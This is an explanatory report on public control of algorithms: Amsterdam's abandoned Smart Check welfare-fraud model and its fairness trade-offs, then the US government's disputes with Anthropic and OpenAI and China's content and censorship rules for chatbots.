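Amsterdam began work on Smart Check in 2019, when the childcare scandal was already national news. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, later investigated the project with *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw*, and the three described it in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each application for welfare and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes without warning. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model, Smart Check, that would send fewer people to the investigators but find a larger share of real problems. It predicted that the model would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million each year.

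The model used 15 pieces of information, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use nationality, gender or age. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, an algorithm that adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information, so staff could see what had raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

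A high score did not by itself stop anyone's benefit. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether the case deserved investigation, a second would investigate and a third would make the decision. Staff also had training and instructions against trusting the model too readily.

The training data was a weakness from the start. It came from about 3,400 past investigations, which the city admitted staff had labelled partly by subjective judgement. If caseworkers had been harsher on one group, the model could learn the same bias. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people on welfare.

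### One model, three measures of unfairness

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were correct. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-citizens than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

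Whether a model is fair depends on what one divides by. Lighthouse Reports published the original model's error rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Applied to 1,000 people in each group, those rates give the following numbers:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Did not need investigation | 530 | 403 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Needed investigation | 470 | 597 |
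| Of these, correctly flagged | 209 | 354 |

The city counted wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in their group. The share was 13.7 per cent for Dutch applicants and 17.7 per cent for the others, or about 30 per cent higher. The city chose this measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

An applicant who has done nothing wrong might prefer to count only the people who needed no investigation. The model wrongly flagged 137 of the 530 Dutch applicants in this group (26 per cent) and 177 of the 403 non-Dutch applicants (44 per cent), so the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants was much wider by this measure.

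An investigator might instead ask how often the model's flags were wrong. The model flagged 346 Dutch applicants and was wrong about 137 of them, or 40 per cent. It was wrong about 33 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged. By this measure, the same model was unfair to Dutch people.

No adjustment could have removed all three gaps at once, because staff had judged that more of the non-Dutch applications needed investigation. If the city had reduced the number of wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants from 177 to 137, it would have satisfied its own measure, but those 137 would still be 34 per cent of the 403 non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 26 per cent for Dutch applicants. The figures are also reliable only if staff correctly judged who needed investigation, which was in doubt.

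### The correction that worked in testing

The team tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) explains the standard method, which sets the weights by dividing the number of cases expected if group and outcome were unrelated by the number actually in the data.

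Suppose staff had judged 200 of 500 Western cases and 300 of 500 non-Western cases worth investigating. If nationality made no difference, they would have judged 250 in each group worth investigating. Each Western case judged worth investigating would therefore count as 250/200, or 1.25 cases, and each such non-Western case as 250/300, or about 0.83. Among the remaining cases, Western ones would count for less and non-Western ones for more. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions.

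After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants were wrongly flagged at almost the same rate. The city's internal tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, considered these results good enough to continue.

The city had also tested its caseworkers, which few governments do before introducing a model. They turned out to be biased as well, but in the opposite direction from the original model:

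| | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model in testing | Roughly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model in the live pilot | Dutch | Women |

Lighthouse Reports found that the original model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that reweighting widened the gap. The city had not tested for differences between parents and non-parents, and did not notice the change.

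### Why it failed in the pilot

Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. It was meant to send fewer people to investigators but sent more, and Lighthouse Reports found that it was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing them. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than foreigners.

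The model probably flagged too many applicants because more than half of the cases in its training data deserved investigation. This made the cut-off of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports did not find a definite cause. Since nationality was not an input to the model, reweighting could work only through information correlated with it, such as a person's addresses or past benefits. If those correlations were different among the people who applied in 2023, a correction that balanced the old data could easily overshoot. Ionescu and colleagues found a related problem in 3,000 simulated health datasets. Reweighting made groups more equal partly by making predictions worse for one of them, while overall accuracy hardly changed. This shows that reweighting can move errors from one group to another,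 but not that it did so in Amsterdam.

Some of the reversal may also have been chance. As an invented example, suppose the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of 800 men and 12.2 per cent of 800 women, a relative difference of 22 per cent. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. A pilot of 1,600 people was therefore probably too small to rule out chance.

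The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the final evaluation found that Smart Check seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer wrongful flags, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports points out that the model had replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. Both accounts agree that the city could not show that the model did not discriminate, which decided the project's fate.

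### How Amsterdam came to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. The city had made preventing unintended discrimination a condition of the project, and he could not be certain that Smart Check met it. This standard was very strict, since caseworkers could not have met it either, but it put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to use the model. The tax authority had set no such condition and, according to Amnesty International, had not assessed the risk of discrimination before it began using its model.

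Groot Wassink also had political reasons to stop. He told the city council that other parties would rightly have criticised him for a pilot that showed enormous bias. After the childcare scandal, any Dutch politician could see that continuing might be politically damaging. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, but the city did not yet rely on it, so it was fairly easy to give up.

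Outsiders could check the city's claims. When Lighthouse Reports requested documents in January 2023, the city handed over the code and technical records at once. In the newsroom's other investigations, this had taken months or years, according to *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back the totals. The journalists had to trust the staff, and the city could not reproduce all of its own earlier results. Still, parents in the childcare scandal had nobody who could examine the model used there for them in this way.

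The people Smart Check would assess also had a chance to object before the city used it. The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, heard about the plan in the autumn of 2021 and told the city to stop in March 2022. Its members wrote that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's data through an algorithm was disproportionate. The city removed age and some other variables in response, but went ahead.

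The council was consulted but had no authority, like the people who commented on OpenAI's rules. It predicted why the pilot would fail, but its objections did not stop it. Elected councillors had even less influence at first, because city officials told them about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. The councillors endorsed the decision to end it on 17 April 2024.

Most of these safeguards depended on the goodwill of the people running the city. The councillors abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, on a proposal the city executive made two weeks after the pilot ended. The official explanation in Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) is that an evaluation found the council was not working properly, and it does not mention Smart Check. Under *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the city executive appoints the members of a new advisory council. The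 executive must consider advice delivered on time but may reject it. Members of the old council cannot join, which the city says is to give other people a turn.

Amsterdam also chose to be unusually open about its model. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, found that fewer than one in five of the 135 countries they studied require governments to disclose the algorithms they use. Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam's welfare fraud model was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. Rotterdam officials said they had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

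Smart Check did not solve the problem of redress. Applicants who were refused a benefit could object and appeal, as with any decision by the city. But applicants who received the benefit after a needless home visit had no refusal to appeal. They could complain about how officials had treated them, but the public accounts of the pilot mention no compensation for people the model wrongly flagged.

### Whether the city should have built it at all

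Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who advised the city, thought the project was wrong from the beginning. He accepted that officials had followed every recommendation for responsible AI but still called the result "fundamentally a bad idea". A model corrected for bias by nationality could still be unfair to migrant women, and one corrected for bias against migrant women could be unfair to those in certain neighbourhoods. Bias is harder to detect in smaller groups because there are fewer cases to test. De Zwart also doubted that a government should be allowed to use records of other people's past behaviour to decide whom to suspect.

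The rarity of fraud strengthens this objection. A model that caught 80 per cent of fraudulent applications and wrongly flagged only 10 per cent of honest ones would be much better than Smart Check. But if 3 per cent of 1,600 applications were fraudulent, it would catch about 38 of the 48 and flag about 155 honest applicants. About four out of five people it sent to investigators would have done nothing wrong. Smart Check also looked for innocent mistakes, which are more common than fraud and which applicants may be glad to have corrected early, so the real proportion of people flagged needlessly would have been lower.

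City officials answered that someone has to decide which applications to investigate. Until 2007, Amsterdam's investigators had visited every applicant at home. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said the aim was to check only people who really needed checking. De Koning wanted another 12 months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on it, pointed out that ending the pilot meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on bias among its staff, but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

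Berkers is right that stopping was not neutral, but that alone does not justify testing the model for another year on people applying for welfare. The city could have tried to reduce its caseworkers' bias without a model. It could also have continued testing the model on old applications, where a mistake would not cause anyone to be investigated.

Amnesty International (2026) opposes the use of government risk profiling in decisions about social benefits and published a report to help people contest such systems. Hilde Weerts, a Dutch researcher on algorithmic fairness, is less sure whether governments should give up fraud algorithms altogether. She said in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can establish discrimination only after it has occurred, and that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

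Bodaar now says that Amsterdam will not use AI to assess welfare applications again. De Zwart has suggested using the technology instead to look for people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied. Anyone wrongly flagged by such a model would receive an unnecessary offer of help.

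## How governments have used their power over AI models in the United States and China

Governments can also control models they do not own. The US government has no stake in Anthropic, but in 2026 it excluded the company from military work and forced it to withdraw two models from the market. The Chinese government sets political limits on what chatbots may tell the public, although private companies own most of the leading chatbots there.

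### The Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The Pentagon's terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could select and attack targets by itself. In late 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

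Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply.

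Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency told its teams to pause work that used Claude. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year.

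Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a revised contract and said "we are very close here". No other American company has received the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

### Why two courts disagreed

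The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on 27 August. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one.

Part of the difference lies in the laws. The law before Lin concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The later law, quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. The majority decided that manipulation in this sense requires no bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, quotes the majority as focusing on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge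 Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to cover deceptive sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms.

The courts also assessed the technical risk differently. Michael had warned in the memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found that it could not, because once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what users ask it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

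The appeals court was more concerned about those new versions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), it reasoned that the Pentagon could not keep using models "trapped in amber" and would therefore depend on whatever Anthropic trained into the next model. The worry is reasonable because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. But it applies to every developer, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

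The rulings contradict each other on free speech. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. Hegseth had denounced the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum said the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. That explanation fits the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from military systems, since Hegseth had ordered in January that all AI contracts include the term. But it does not explain why he also tried to stop contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military.

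Both rulings remain in force. Lin's ruling cancelled the government-wide ban and one designation, but the other designation still excludes Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

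Anthropic might not regain the military work even if it wins in court. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI workload to other suppliers by September. Lin had also made clear that the Pentagon was free to choose any supplier.

### Whether a supplier should limit lawful uses

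The Pentagon's central argument is that a company makes defence policy without a democratic mandate when it forbids a use that Congress permits and the president wants. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. People who distrust this administration may like Anthropic's restrictions, but another company could just as easily refuse to help defend an ally its owners disliked.

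Another argument is that a commander under attack could not wait for a company's permission. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its restrictions. He also doubted that the software would keep working when it was needed, because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

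The argument for a supplier's restrictions depends on gaps in the law, not on executives being wiser than elected officials. For example, American agencies have bought location records from data brokers that they might have needed a warrant to demand from a phone company. People once had to read such records, which limited how many citizens an agency could follow, but a model could assemble a profile of almost everyone. The main American rule requiring human judgement over autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the defence secretary can change without asking Congress. Where no statute applies, permitting "all lawful uses" lets the Pentagon set its own limits, which is close to the self-regulation that failed at the nuclear weapons plants.

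Hegseth wrote that "the Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone" would decide the future of the armed forces, which assumes that the president and the public always want the same thing. They are most likely to disagree about surveillance, because Anthropic's restriction protected the American public from it. If a surveillance programme were classified, the public could not vote against it because they would not know about it, just as Hanford's neighbours did not know about the iodine release.

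Still, a contract is a weak protection. Anthropic could have given up the restrictions for money, and it had no technical way to enforce them or to check whether the Pentagon followed them. Other companies could take its place, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

The democratic argument therefore justifies the Pentagon in buying from another supplier, a switch Amodei had offered to make easier, but not in trying to cut Anthropic off from customers outside the military. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. If every supplier accepts them, the remaining protections are the laws Congress has passed, the courts and the Pentagon's own rules.

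Constantin reports that a presidential memorandum in June required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying models that troops depend on. The rule protects troops from a sudden shutdown, but it could also delay a supplier that wants to fix a dangerous fault.

### Two models withdrawn for 19 days

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, off the market. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the action against Fable 5 as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners". But Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) point out in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* that Anthropic suspended both models for all users, including Americans. A company that can't quickly verify its users' nationality may have no other way to comply. Access returned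 on 1 July.

Observers disagreed about the motive for the withdrawal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes it to security fears. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a critic who suspected that officials were not seriously frightened and wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Neither account proves the motive. Anthropic itself had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, so it objected only to how officials had used that power.

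The motive would have been easier to judge if the Commerce Department had published in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to export, because outsiders could then have compared Fable 5 with a rival. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* instead describes "case-by-case interventions without clear rules". Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law for challenging federal agencies, one of the laws Lin relied on in the Pentagon case. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, but that is usually harder than showing that an agency acted without good reasons.

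### A voluntary testing scheme with unpublished terms

An executive order that Trump had signed earlier in June proposed a more regular procedure, a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order does not require developers to get a licence, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have required one without authority from Congress.

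OpenAI's experience suggests that refusing may be difficult. On 26 June, it confirmed that it would initially offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of users vetted by the government. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration and said such a process should not "become the long-term default". OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two products. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) treats the restricted release of GPT-5.6 as evidence that the government was not singling out Anthropic. An October article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, also called the result a licensing system in practice (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*).

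Governments have good reasons to test models before release. Their specialists may know about threats that a company doesn't, and a limited release gives defenders time to repair software before attackers can use the same model. Officials may also need to keep the test questions secret, much as they protect weapons designs.

Secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information. The public therefore cannot check what counts as a failed test, who makes the final decision or whether a developer can appeal. The table gives the answers to the six questions for all three American interventions.

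| | Exclusion from defence work | June withdrawal | Pre-release testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses? | The president appoints the defence secretary, with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss the secretary alone | The same rules apply to the commerce secretary | The president directs the agencies involved; developers keep their own managers |
| Who sets the aims? | The defence secretary, who wants all lawful uses | Commerce officials, under export law | The president, by executive order; the detailed terms are secret |
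| Who can inspect? | The Pentagon tests the models; judges can examine its reasons | Government officials, without clear public rules | Government testers |
| Who can stop the system? | The defence secretary, within the Pentagon's supply chain | The Commerce Department | Formally the developer, though officials got OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 |
| Who can obtain redress? | Anthropic, through two courts | Anthropic, on narrow legal grounds; its customers have little recourse | The administration has published no appeal procedure |
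| Who pays? | Anthropic in lost sales, taxpayers for replacing Claude | Anthropic and its customers | The developer, if testing delays its sales |

The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, fears that a president could use this leverage to demand changes to models' answers. It warns that the US government could become more like China's, which can veto AI products and their output.

### China's content rules

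China publishes more of its rules for approving models than the Trump administration does. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with six other bodies in 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values". It forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity, as well as discrimination, pornography and the promotion of terrorism.

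A company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. A 2024 technical document explains how to test the model. Assessors ask the model at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions.

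The model also can't refuse more than 5 per cent of a sample of permitted questions, which cover subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes. A developer therefore has to train the model to give acceptable answers, because a model that avoided politics altogether would fail the test. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

China's Cyberspace Administration and other authorities can inspect a service and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. They can order the company to correct violations and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Users may complain to the company or to the authorities, but they have no way under the rules to challenge a refusal that the government wanted. The company bears the cost of compliance and any penalty.

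### How often Chinese models refuse political questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, in both Chinese and English. DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent of the questions and Baidu's refused 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3 per cent.

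When the Chinese models did answer, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. A model might make such a mistake because its developer trained it to avoid the truth, or because its training text came from the censored Chinese internet and contained little about him. Pan and Xu found that answers differed less between Chinese and English prompts than between Chinese and American models. This suggests that developers' decisions affect the answers too, not just censored training text.

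The refusal rate depends heavily on the questions. Promptfoo, an American company that makes software for testing AI, found in January 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 refused about 85 per cent of 1,360 prompts. Promptfoo had chosen subjects that Chinese censors consider sensitive, so the figure is weak evidence of how R1 handled politics in general.

Counting refusals also misses cases where a model answers with propaganda. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The centre belongs to a government that competes with China, and it chose which narratives to count, but its result is consistent with Pan and Xu's finding about accuracy. These tests all used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

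### State-owned developers and private ones under state direction

None of the four Chinese developers in Pan and Xu's study was majority state-owned. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, and Baidu is listed on the stock market. The Chinese state could restrict their models' answers without owning the companies, although it holds small stakes with special rights in subsidiaries of some large technology firms.

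State bodies build models too. China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, developed the TeleChat models, and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences built one called Zidong Taichu. In 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that a research institute under the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates companies' models, had made a chatbot trained partly on Xi Jinping's political philosophy.

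Ownership still makes some difference. The state and the Communist Party choose the leaders of a company such as China Telecom and can direct its investments. DeepSeek's founder can choose the company's research and decide to publish its models, as long as the service it offers the public complies with the law. But Pan and Xu did not test any models from state-owned developers, so their results can't show whether those developers censor more than private ones.

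Chinese law describes state property as belonging to "the whole people". By that definition, TeleChat is as publicly owned as a model can be. But Chinese citizens cannot vote out the officials who decide what it may tell them about the government, or lawfully launch a public chatbot in China that ignores those limits. Foreigners have more freedom with some Chinese models. In 2025 the American company Perplexity downloaded the open weights of DeepSeek's R1 and retrained the model to answer questions that the original refused.

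### What courts, legislatures and the press could do

American judges could make the government defend its actions with evidence. Lin found that the Pentagon's official record of its reasons consisted of a single four-page memorandum. She suspended the measures within a month of Trump's order and cancelled most of them five months later. However, she couldn't make the Pentagon trust Anthropic, and the other court deferred much more to officials on national security. Courts also can't write the missing law on AI surveillance.

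Congress could write that law, limit the supply-chain law to hostile suppliers, or require the administration to publish the testing framework. But the law that Lin considered required Hegseth to notify congressional committees of the designation, not to get their approval. He did not say in his letters which milder measures he had considered.

Journalists exposed the restrictions on GPT-5.6 before OpenAI confirmed them, but could not obtain the framework. They can sue to enforce a request for government records, though officials may claim a national security exemption and the case can take years.

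Chinese institutions have much less power over the state. A company can sue a government agency, but the Communist Party leads the courts, and judges cannot strike down national regulations. Courts do sometimes protect people from AI companies. In 2024, a court in Guangzhou ordered an AI company to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) because its service had generated images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, without permission.

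In theory, the National People's Congress could change the content rules, but the Communist Party controls who sits in it, and the full Congress has never rejected a bill. Chinese journalists have exposed dangerous products and corrupt local officials, but they could not campaign against the Cyberspace Administration as the newspaper *Trouw* did against the Dutch tax authority, because the government censors newspapers as well as AI models.
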